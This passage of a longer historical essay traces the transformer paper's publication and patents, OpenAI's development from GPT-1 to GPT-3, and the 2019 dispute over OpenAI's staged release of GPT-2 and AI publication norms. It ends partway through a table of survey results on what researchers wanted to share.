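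This reviewer had also spent a lot of time reimplementing the model, and found that the paper left out many settings, which had to be extracted from the code. The training schedule also caused trouble, as a simple method that worked for the LSTM seemed to fail on the transformer. A network's learning rate determines how far each correction shifts its weights. The team raised the rate steadily over the first 4,000 steps and then lowered it in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. A second reviewer complained that the paper lacked a mathematical definition of multi-head attention, which the later version includes. The third, who did not mention trying to replicate the model, thought the paper had enough detail to do so.

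The best-documented early reimplementation came from Harvard. *The Annotated Transformer* (Rush, 2018), published that April, reprinted most of the paper with about 400 lines of working code between its paragraphs. Rush found the paper very clearly written but reported that many people considered the model "quite difficult to implement correctly." He added a warning next to the learning rate formula that this part was very important.

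Rush's 400 lines left out parts of the full system, including the search method that chooses among possible translations and the averaging of several saved versions of the model. With these added, his group's software scored 26.9 BLEU for English to German, 0.4 points below Google's base model but above the best system from before the transformer. Small differences in how groups calculate BLEU make such comparisons uncertain. Rush also provided trained models to download. Amazon had its own version by then, in a translation toolkit called Sockeye, and slides from a Stanford course (2019) listed it alongside tensor2tensor.

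Within ten months, a university group had roughly reproduced the result. Outsiders still lacked the team's practical know-how and its failed experiments, which would have shown them which changes were not worth trying. This slowed them down, but the code filled most of the other gaps.

Google also had far more computing power and text than any university, which would matter a great deal for larger models. But in 2017 nobody knew how much better a transformer would become with a thousand times more of both, and the paper's comparison of two model sizes was only a small hint.

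### The patent

Google filed a provisional patent application for the design on 23 May 2017, twenty days before the preprint, according to the filing history in a later patent by Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues (2020), *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks*. The order was important because in Europe an inventor who publishes first generally loses the right to a patent, while American law allows a year after publication to file.

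The first American patent, US 10,452,978, followed in October 2019. It covers a system that turns one sequence into another with an encoder and a decoder that both rely on self-attention. The description, which it shares with the later patent, lists possible uses well beyond translation, including speech recognition, answering questions, summarising documents, suggesting treatments from medical records, and producing an image from text.

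Many later language models, including OpenAI's GPT series, have a decoder but no encoder. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is the current legal situation with patents different?* concluded that Google's patent therefore does not cover GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That may be true of the first patent, but the commenter overlooked the second. In September 2019 Google filed a continuation, which keeps the original application's date but can claim the invention differently. The first claim of the resulting patent, by Shazeer and colleagues, describes a decoder that applies self-attention to the outputs before the current position, using queries, keys and values, and does not mention an encoder.

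A court might still read this claim narrowly, since it refers to turning an input sequence into an output sequence and a language model continues a text. Google has tried to cover that case in a separate application, *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020), which describes the decoder-only form and also names Shazeer as an inventor. Google has also extended the original patent family with a Canadian patent and a new American application in January 2024.

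Google does not appear to have sued anyone over these patents, although its main competitors have built their businesses on transformers. It has never explained why. Part of the reason is probably that large technology companies often hold patents mainly for defence, so they can countersue if a competitor sues them. The licence for tensor2tensor also gives people who use that code some protection against patent claims, though it would not necessarily protect a company that wrote its own version.

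Google attached one explicit restriction to the paper itself. According to a notice at the top of the current version by Vaswani and colleagues, people may reproduce the tables and figures only in journalistic or scholarly works.

### Why Google let it out

Very little public evidence shows who approved the paper and what they considered. At the NVIDIA panel, the researchers talked about how they built the transformer and where the field was going. No manager involved seems to have given a public account of the decision.

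The patent filing shows that someone at Google thought the work might have commercial value and had the lawyers file before the paper was published. With an application in place, publishing would have seemed fairly safe, and it fitted the company's usual practice.

In Advisor Perspectives' *AI superstars that Google lost* (2023), former Google scientists and engineers said that at the time they needed several layers of management to approve their ideas. The column also describes many researchers at Google Brain, where several of the eight worked, as preoccupied with career advancement and their visibility on papers because the division had no clear strategy. Polosukhin complained that Google "doesn't move" unless an idea is a billion-dollar business. If this is accurate, it was much easier for a researcher there to publish a new idea than to turn it into a product. But these are memories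 from six years later, some from people who had left to start their own companies, and they concern products more than the approval of papers.

There is no record of anyone objecting to the paper's publication in 2017. The three conference reviewers asked for clearer definitions, significance tests and an experiment on long sentences, but did not raise the possibility of misuse. It would have been strange if they had, because the model could translate a sentence into German or French and work out its grammar, and Google Translate already offered translation for free.

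## From a translation model to GPT-3: what OpenAI took from published work and what it added, 2017 to 2020

Two months before the transformer preprint went online, OpenAI published a language model built on a recurrent network. Its main author, Alec Radford, had joined in 2016 and wanted to find out whether language models were useful for anything. He later told Steven Levy of *Wired* that people then saw them as "novelty toys" that only occasionally produced a sensible sentence. His first attempt used two billion Reddit comments and failed, according to the copy of Levy's article on Readwise. OpenAI had little computing power, so Radford turned to a narrower subject, Amazon product reviews.

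### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million reviews, which took four GPUs about a month. They found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, although they had trained it without labels for this. That unit alone was enough to classify 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units added only 0.6 points. The network generated praise when they fixed the unit at a positive value and mostly complaints when they fixed it at a negative one.

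Labelled examples are expensive because people have to write the labels, while unlabelled text is plentiful. With only a few hundred labelled sentences, the network beat every earlier result on a standard test that provides nearly 7,000 for training.

It did less well on other kinds of text. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point when the researchers gave it ten thousand times as many labelled examples. They suspected that a network trained on product reviews had learned little about hospitality or location, and that it relied mainly on the last few sentences of a long review.

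In an interview transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever called this work the precursor to GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. He said the hard part had been realising that predicting the next token was worth doing. OpenAI therefore had this goal, and some evidence for it, before the transformer existed.

### How OpenAI's researchers remember the paper

Sutskever told the podcast Eye on A.I. in 2023 that the transformer's advantage in linking distant words was clear to him and his colleagues "literally the next day", and that OpenAI switched to it right away. The quotation comes from an automatic transcript, Coconote's *Ilya Sutskever's Insights on AI Evolution*. Radford told Levy that he made more progress in two weeks with the transformer than in the previous two years.

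These are memories from 2023, when everyone involved knew how the story had turned out. Levy also writes that Sutskever was one of only a few people who understood the paper's importance. That claim is hard to reconcile with the conference reviewer who called the paper the talk of the community in 2017. But OpenAI moved fairly quickly, publishing GPT-1 on 11 June 2018, one day short of a year after the preprint.

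Greg Brockman recalled that Sutskever reacted by saying, "That's what we've been waiting for." He told Levy this was OpenAI's strategy, to push hard on a problem and trust that someone, at OpenAI or elsewhere in the field, would find the missing ingredient. When that person worked elsewhere, the strategy depended on them publishing what they found.

### Google removes the encoder

In January 2018, Google published another useful paper, *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh and colleagues, 2018). The researchers wanted a network to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from web pages about its subject. For a typical article, the search results alone came to about 49,000 words, so they ranked the paragraphs by how well each matched the article's title and gave the network only the best matches. Even so, the standard transformer failed to learn when its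 input reached 2,000 tokens.

They solved this by removing the encoder. They joined the source text and the finished article into one long sequence, with a separator token between them, and trained the decoder to predict every token from the ones before it. To generate a new article, they gave the model the source text and the separator and let it continue. Removing the encoder nearly halved the number of weights, and the model also learned from predicting the source text. A decoder-only model is a language model, so developers can train it on any text, without pairs of inputs and correct outputs.

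The standard transformer, given 500 tokens of source text, scored 34.2 on a measure of overlap with the real article. The decoder-only model, given 4,000 tokens, scored 33.6, though it predicted the articles' tokens more accurately. Removing the encoder therefore did not improve the overlap by itself, but it allowed longer inputs. Liu and colleagues reached 11,000 tokens with further changes that saved memory, and their best model scored 38.8. An LSTM scored 12.7, but it was very small, with two layers of 128 units.

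Noam Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser, from the transformer team, were among the paper's authors.

### GPT-1

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues took GPT-1's decoder-only design from Liu's paper, which they cited in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. The model had 117 million weights, according to the excerpt from Levy's article *What OpenAI Really Wants* in Longreads (2023).

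They trained it in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy or adventure. They chose books because these contain long continuous passages. Another dataset of similar size had its sentences in random order. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make this sum as large as possible:

L₁ = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

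Here uᵢ is the token at position i, and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. OpenAI trained the model on passages of 512 tokens.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, they trained the model a little further on labelled examples of one task, usually going through them only three times. They added a small output layer for the answer and rewrote each task as a single string of tokens. To test whether one sentence follows from another, for instance, they wrote the first sentence, a dollar sign and the second. For a multiple-choice question, they added each possible answer to the question in turn and compared the results. During fine-tuning the model also kept practising next-token prediction, so the quantity to maximise was:

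L₃ = L₂ + 0.5 × L₁

L₂ is the same kind of sum for the correct labels.

GPT-1 set records on nine of twelve datasets. It answered 59.0% of the questions correctly on English exams for Chinese schools, compared with 53.3% for the best earlier system, and chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, up from 77.6%. It did worse than an earlier system on a dataset of only 2,490 examples. On film reviews it scored 91.3%, below the 93.2% of a later version of OpenAI's recurrent model.

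Radford and his colleagues then replaced the transformer with an LSTM and kept the rest of the method. The average score over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 69.1. When they kept the transformer but left out pretraining, the average fell to 59.9. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the transformer at this size. The comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage, because the transformer had twelve layers and the LSTM had one.

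Pretraining also came from earlier work. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google had pretrained LSTMs as language models and fine-tuned them in 2015, and that Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder had developed the method further in early 2018. OpenAI took smaller parts from published work too, including the method that Rico Sennrich and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh had introduced for cutting text into tokens, and Adam, Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba's algorithm for adjusting the weights.

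At this point OpenAI was still working at a scale that a good university group could have matched. GPT-1 was less than 50% larger than the sentiment network, which had roughly 80 million weights, and OpenAI trained GPT-1 in a month on eight GPUs.

The paper also describes a small experiment that later became important. The researchers gave the pretrained model, without any fine-tuning, a film review followed by the word "very", and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. The model's accuracy on tests like this rose steadily during pretraining, so it was apparently learning to do tasks that nobody had trained it to do.

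### BERT

Four months later, in October 2018, Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google published BERT, which kept the encoder and dropped the decoder. During pretraining they selected 15% of the tokens, hid most of them and trained the model to guess the originals from the words on both sides. GPT-1 could use only the words before each position. Context from both sides helps a model interpret a sentence but makes it badly suited to writing one.

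Devlin and colleagues adopted the pretraining and fine-tuning recipe for BERT, and made one version the same size as GPT-1 to compare the two. That version scored 4.5 points higher on average over eight tasks, although it had also trained on Wikipedia, which gave it about four times as much text. The larger version, with 340 million weights, scored 80.5 on the public leaderboard for these tasks, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1.

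Google released BERT's code and weights within weeks and was using BERT in its search engine a year later, so Google also benefited from OpenAI's paper. BERT was the more useful model for most researchers in 2019, because they wanted to classify text and answer questions about it, and they could download BERT and fine-tune it cheaply.

### GPT-2

OpenAI kept the decoder-only design. According to Readwise, Radford had concluded that OpenAI could get the most out of the transformer by training it on far more text, an idea his colleague Rewon Child called "Big Transformer".

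GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. The team trained it on text from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, reasoning that people had found these pages worth reading. They collected 40 gigabytes of text this way without paying anyone to select it.

They then tested GPT-2 without any fine-tuning. It set records on seven of eight datasets used to measure how well a model predicts text. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") to the end of an article and let the model continue. The summaries often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. On the English-to-French test from the transformer paper, it scored 5 BLEU, compared with 41.8 for that paper's larger model. It could barely translate,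 but nobody had trained it to, and the team had tried to remove pages in other languages from its data.

GPT-2's results across its four sizes mattered more than any single score. Larger versions did better on most tasks, and even the largest had not yet learned all it could from its training data. OpenAI at first withheld the largest version because it feared misuse.

### The scaling laws

By 2019 OpenAI had good reason to think that a larger model would be better, but not how much better, which matters to anyone deciding whether to spend millions on one. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to estimate this. They trained many transformers, the largest with about 1.5 billion weights, and measured each model's loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower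 loss means better predictions. When neither data nor training time was a limit, the loss followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of weights, not counting those that turn tokens and positions into vectors. For a model the size of GPT-2, N is about 1.5 × 10⁹. Dividing the formula's constant by N gives roughly 58,700, and raising this to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.30), or 10%, for the correct token. For a model with 175 billion weights, the same calculation gives a loss of 1.60 and a typical probability of 20%. Each doubling of the model's size reduces the loss by only about 5%, but nothing in the formula suggested that the improvement would soon stop.

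The estimate for 175 billion weights is for a model more than a hundred times larger than any they had tested. It covers only the accuracy of the model's predictions, so nobody could use it to calculate whether the model would be able to add numbers or write a news story.

Kaplan and colleagues also compared transformers with LSTMs of various sizes. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as the transformers did, but they stopped improving after roughly the first hundred tokens. The transformers continued to benefit from earlier text through the whole passage of about 1,000 tokens. This comparison is better evidence for the transformer than OpenAI's 2018 test because it covers many sizes and shows where the difference arises. It suggests that someone scaling up an LSTM in 2020 would have got less improvement for the same money.

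Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had already shown in December 2017 that performance improves along a predictable curve, for translation, speech and images as well as language models. OpenAI's researchers worked out the relationship for transformers in more detail, and OpenAI acted on it. Their advice to use most of any extra computing power for larger models was a costly mistake. DeepMind showed in 2022, with its Chinchilla model, that it was better to increase the amount of training text as fast as the size of the model.

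### GPT-3

In May 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI published a 75-page paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Its design was nearly the same as GPT-2's. The main change was that in alternate layers each token used only some of the earlier tokens, which saved computation. OpenAI had published this method in 2019.

| Model | Layers | Numbers in each token's vector | Weights | Training text |
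|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 12 | 768 | 117 million | About 7,000 books |
| GPT-2 | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia |

The design changed so little from GPT-1 to GPT-3 that one formula gives the approximate number of weights in the layers of both. In each layer, attention has about 4 × d² weights and the feed-forward network about 8 × d², where d is the length of a token's vector, so the total is about 12 × d² × the number of layers. For GPT-3 this gives 12 × 12,288² × 96, or 174 billion, and the vectors for the tokens themselves account for most of the remaining weights. For GPT-1 it gives 85 million, and the token vectors add another 31 million.

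GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its input. A user might write a few English sentences, each followed by its French translation, then add a new English sentence and let the model continue. This required no further training, since the model's weights did not change. On the French test where GPT-2 had scored 5, GPT-3 scored 32.6 with examples like these. That was still well below the score of the 2017 transformer, which could only do the task it had been trained on.

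With a few examples, GPT-3 also added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but it got only about 9% of five-digit sums right. On a set of harder language tasks, it scored 71.8, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. On one of these tasks, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues found that the loss continued to fall roughly as the scaling laws predicted. OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access through its own service.

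### What OpenAI added

| Ingredient of GPT-3 | Who published it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, the training algorithm | Kingma and Ba | December 2014 |
| Method for cutting text into tokens | Sennrich and colleagues, Edinburgh | August 2015 |
| Pretraining a language model for other tasks | Dai and Le, Google | November 2015 |
| Transformer | Vaswani and colleagues, Google | June 2017 |
| Decoder-only transformer | Liu and colleagues, Google | January 2018 |
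| Pretraining such a transformer on books | Radford and colleagues, OpenAI | June 2018 |
| Giving the model tasks as plain text, without fine-tuning | OpenAI, with GPT-2 | February 2019 |
| Limited attention in alternate layers | OpenAI | April 2019 |
| Scaling laws for transformers | Kaplan and colleagues, OpenAI | January 2020 |

Most of the basic design came from outside OpenAI, and the two most important parts came from Google. OpenAI's largest contribution was the bet on scale. Sutskever had "a very strong belief that bigger is better", as he put it in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), and the scaling laws gave that belief quantitative support. Training GPT-3 took about 14,000 times as much computation as training the larger transformer of 2017.

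Other companies were also building larger transformers, though none went nearly as far as OpenAI. Google published one with 11 billion weights in October 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion the following February. Adam D'Angelo, who was on OpenAI's board, exaggerated when he told Levy that nobody else did the work of scaling up the transformer.

OpenAI also worked extensively on the training data. Most of GPT-3's text came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that contains a lot of rubbish. The team trained a program to recognise pages similar to those Reddit users had recommended, kept mainly those pages, and removed near-duplicates. This reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to about 570 gigabytes. The team then added books, Wikipedia and a larger version of GPT-2's collection, and sampled the better sources more often during training.

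GPT-3 was harder to engineer than any earlier GPT model. At two bytes per weight, its weights take up 350 gigabytes, and the GPUs of the time held at most 32. Storing the model required at least eleven GPUs, and training it required many more, constantly exchanging results. D'Angelo said OpenAI had to become more like an engineering organisation, with researchers giving up their own projects for "more tedious, less elegant work". That way of working suited OpenAI better than it would have suited a lab where people built their careers on separate papers.

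OpenAI nearly ran out of money before it could do any of this. Musk stopped funding it in early 2018 after the other leaders refused to let him take control, and Reid Hoffman, another early donor, paid the salaries for a while, according to Readwise. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment but capped investors' profits. The venture capital firm Khosla Ventures invested $50 million, and Microsoft followed with $1 billion that July and provided the computers on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Google already had the money and computers to train a model of this size.

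## GPT-2 and the first dispute over withholding a model, 2018 to 2021

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version because it worried that people might misuse the full model. Three of the people who signed the announcement had suggested a year earlier that AI researchers might sometimes have to publish less.

### Two texts of 2018

Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei were among the 26 people who wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI over the next five years. The group accepted that open publication helped researchers build on each other's work, but also gave better tools to anyone who wanted to do harm. They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing a result or withhold it. In computer security, it was already customary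 for people who found a flaw in an important program to give its developers time to fix it before describing it publicly.

Brundage and colleagues suggested investigating four ideas, without endorsing any of them. Researchers in sensitive areas could assess the risks of a result before publishing it. A company could let customers use a model over the internet without showing them how it worked. Trusted organisations could share some results only with each other. AI researchers could learn from other fields that handle dangerous knowledge, such as biology.

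They saw that a company might abuse these ideas by claiming to protect the public when it was really protecting itself from competitors, so they wanted anyone who withheld research to explain why publicly. They also doubted that secrecy would stop well-funded attackers, who could steal the code.

In its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Sutskever had told Musk much the same about publishing in his private email of January 2016. The Charter did not explain how dangerous a result would have to be for OpenAI to withhold it, or who would decide. The passage on publishing was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

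### What OpenAI withheld

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-2's weights, training code or dataset. It did publish a paper on the method, a version of the model with about a twelfth as many weights, and the code for generating text.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, phishing and fake or abusive posts on social media. GPT-2 wrote well enough to make these uses plausible, but it wasn't reliable. On familiar topics such as Brexit it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. After fine-tuning it on Amazon reviews, the team could generate reviews with a chosen star rating, which sellers could use to promote bad products.

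The team knew that some other groups could reproduce the model. By withholding it, they hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models might do. They called the decision an experiment and said they were not sure it was right.

OpenAI withheld the GPT-2 model but published its method in a paper that any competitor could read. The paper was more useful than the weights to a lab considering building a model like GPT-3. OpenAI explained that controlling the underlying techniques would slow down the whole field because they were so central to AI research.

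In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing the smaller versions first and watching what people did with them.

| Date (2019) | Weights in the model | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a standard agreement for sharing models |
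| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later corrected them.)

OpenAI gave four universities and institutes early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell studied whether people believed the text GPT-2 produced, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how easily software could recognise the text.

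### The students' copy

The public had no access to the full model for about six months. In August 2019, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-weight version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion weights for anyone to download.

The students first had to rebuild the dataset, which OpenAI had kept private. OpenAI had described in the paper how it chose the pages, so the students collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and called the result OpenWebText. For training, they adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its settings. They estimated that training the model from scratch with their code would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, excluding their own time and OpenAI's earlier work to find out that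 the method was worth trying.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. The two students had no experience with language models and still reproduced many of the GPT-2 paper's results. They wanted to show that doing so didn't take an elite lab with a lot of money and PhDs, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. They also argued that their model would help people recognise machine-written text, since the best detectors were large language models.

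The OpenWebText dataset remained in use longer than the model. Facebook's researchers used it that summer to train a language model called RoBERTa, and OpenAI then built its own detector on RoBERTa. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes how interest in OpenWebText grew again after ChatGPT appeared.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five other groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion weights. Some groups followed OpenAI's example. Grover's developers held back their larger versions at first, and the software company Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but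 possible. In this case, it lasted only until two students disagreed.

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 also fell quickly. By 2024, a program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, could train the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

### Whether people believed the text, and whether anyone misused it

Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. But a person had first picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist probably would, so the 72% figure doesn't describe the model's average output.

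Kreps and McCain also compared three sizes of the model. On a ten-point scale, people gave text from the 355-million-parameter version an average credibility of 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model in November. The larger increase between the first two could have been an argument against releasing the 774-million version in August, but by November it was too late to take that version back.

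The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and found that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but not that any had tried.

OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which sounds better than it is. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, and that the detector catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so five out of six accusations will be false. If it were right 99.9% of the time on both kinds, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and only 990 human ones. OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. It released the detector anyway, though it knew that this would also help people avoid detection.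 (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed a framework for weighing such effects in 2020.)

OpenAI's staff looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and forums where people spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) divides potential misusers into people with few skills and little money, people who could program well enough to build a spam tool, and highly skilled organisations, often working for a government. The staff found people in the first two groups discussing misuse, but found no code and very few explicit plans. Most of these people seemed to know little about machine learning, and their discussions had declined by mid-May.

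OpenAI had no good way to observe the third group. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but not how those governments had used them. OpenAI's conclusion in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" was therefore fairly good evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about governments.

### The objections

Many prominent researchers criticised OpenAI's decision. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested it was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

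The accusation of hype is hard to test because it concerns OpenAI's motives. The announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, but a company that only wanted attention would have had little reason to spend months negotiating with research partners, or to report afterwards that it had found almost no misuse. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the publicity may have worked against its stated aim by giving some people the idea of misusing the model. Solaiman and colleagues believed that the press coverage had prompted people on the forums to start discussing misuse.

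Critics also objected that the decision harmed reproducibility. Until November, only OpenAI and its partners could run the model that had set the records, so other researchers could not check the results directly. OpenAI offered other researchers about 250,000 sample texts from each version under each setting. It also shared the larger models with outside groups under a legal agreement, but it chose the groups itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, pointed out that outside auditors may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. It therefore recommended that a neutral third party decide who gets early access.

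People also disagreed about whether GPT-2 was dangerous. Some compared it to Photoshop, which had made it easy to fake photographs without ruining public life. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answers that fakes had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, makes a case for release. It does not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model, but says this side of the argument had received too little thoughtful attention.

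OpenAI's division of potential misusers into three groups supports the critics better than the comparison with Photoshop does. Governments could train their own model, so withholding the weights would hardly have slowed them. Amateurs couldn't do much even with the smaller versions. The third group could build a spam tool around a finished model but could not train one. Withholding the model might have stopped them, but only until August, when they could download the students' copy.

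The delay also set some researchers back more than others. NVIDIA could train a bigger model than the one OpenAI was withholding, while a student without $50,000 in computing credits had to wait. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned that reduced openness could leave a few wealthy groups and nations in control of AI.

OpenAI's main reply was that it had never expected to keep the model secret for long. It wanted time for researchers to study the risks and for the public to become more sceptical of what they read. It did get some useful research in those nine months, and other developers began to think more carefully about release. It is impossible to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of visible misuse could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that people needed more time to learn how to misuse it. The model's poor reliability makes the first explanation more likely. OpenAI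 expected more misuse once such models became more coherent.

OpenAI published GPT-2's method on the first day, so the episode provided no evidence about withholding methods. If anything, it showed that keeping weights secret offers little protection when the method is public and training is cheap. Far fewer people can repeat the students' experiment when training costs millions, as it did with GPT-3.

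Clark looked back on GPT-2 in 2024, after leaving OpenAI. In a passage quoted in *3rd June 2024* (Willison, 2024), he warned that it is very hard to know in advance how severe the effects of an imagined risk will be, and that this is "a big problem" when people use such risks to justify policy. He still supported a less dramatic recommendation from 2019, that governments should systematically monitor how AI spreads and affects society.

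### Five questions and some recommendations

Whittlestone and Ovadya tried to make the debate less polarised by asking what each side believed. They thought people mainly disagreed about how large the risks of misuse and of secrecy were, whether withholding would work, and how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive. Someone who thought GPT-2 was harmless might still want to practise withholding it if they expected such systems soon.

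They then set out five questions for the field:

1. What options are there for releasing research?
2. When should researchers use each option?
3. What process should they follow to decide?
4. Who should take part in the decision?
5. Who should manage and pay for all this?

The first question is what to release, when, and to whom. OpenAI answered it in detail for GPT-2, releasing the paper at once, the weights in four steps, and the larger versions early to a few partners. Its answer to the fourth question was weaker, since it consulted outsiders but made the decision itself. In other fields, outside bodies classify dangerous organisms for biologists and coordinate the disclosure of software flaws for security researchers. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought AI research might need similar institutions, partly so that labs could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to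 themselves.

The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and charities, seemed a natural place to develop publication norms. It held a dinner with OpenAI in early 2019 to discuss them and began a project on them that summer. In May 2020 it ran two workshops with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The institute drew on the workshops to make six recommendations of its own.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposes expert panels to help with difficult publication decisions, and stricter requirements for riskier papers. Reviewers would imagine how a system might affect people in different social positions, and before starting a project, researchers would publish the results they expected. All conferences would require statements about a paper's impact on society. It also calls for longer papers with room for failed experiments. That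 would be good for science, but a norm meant to make publication safer could also help competitors catch up faster, because it would give them the kind of know-how that the transformer paper had left out.

The Partnership on AI published six recommendations in May 2021. It wanted labs to consider a project's consequences earlier, and conferences to create a separate review process for risky papers. The Partnership could not make anyone follow its advice.

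### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS, the conference where the Google team had presented the transformer, required every submission to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Ethics advisers also reviewed some of the papers. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year. It rejected four of them on ethical grounds, according to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

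The Montreal institute welcomed the requirement but worried that the statements might become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. Authors usually wrote them after finishing the work, when they were keen to publish. The statements were also least useful for general methods. If the conference had asked the transformer's inventors for one in 2017, they would probably have written about better translation. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested assessing risks at the start of a project, but recognised that this was difficult because much AI research develops general abilities that people can use in many ways.

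In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the required separate statement with a checklist on which authors indicated whether they had discussed possible harms to society. They could answer "no" with an explanation. Ethics reviewers continued to examine papers that other reviewers had flagged.

### What researchers wanted to share

Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. They wrote to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and their papers had fewer citations.

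In one question, Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions, including companies and governments, should practise "pre-publication review", which they defined as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication for any work with "some chance of adverse impacts". The discussion had to include the senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change the outcome, for instance by leading them not to publish some of the research. Zhang and colleagues also asked people to consider how much of researchers' time the review would take.

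Of the 373 who answered, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed, while 33% disagreed and 6% did not know. A 59% majority therefore supported review, but the review in question required only a serious conversation among colleagues, so someone could agree and still believe that researchers should publish nearly everything.

The survey also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of a result. Each person rated three of them. A rating of 5 meant "it must be shared every time", 4 meant researchers needed a very strong reason not to share, and 3 meant they should be encouraged to share.

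| Part of the result | Average rating |
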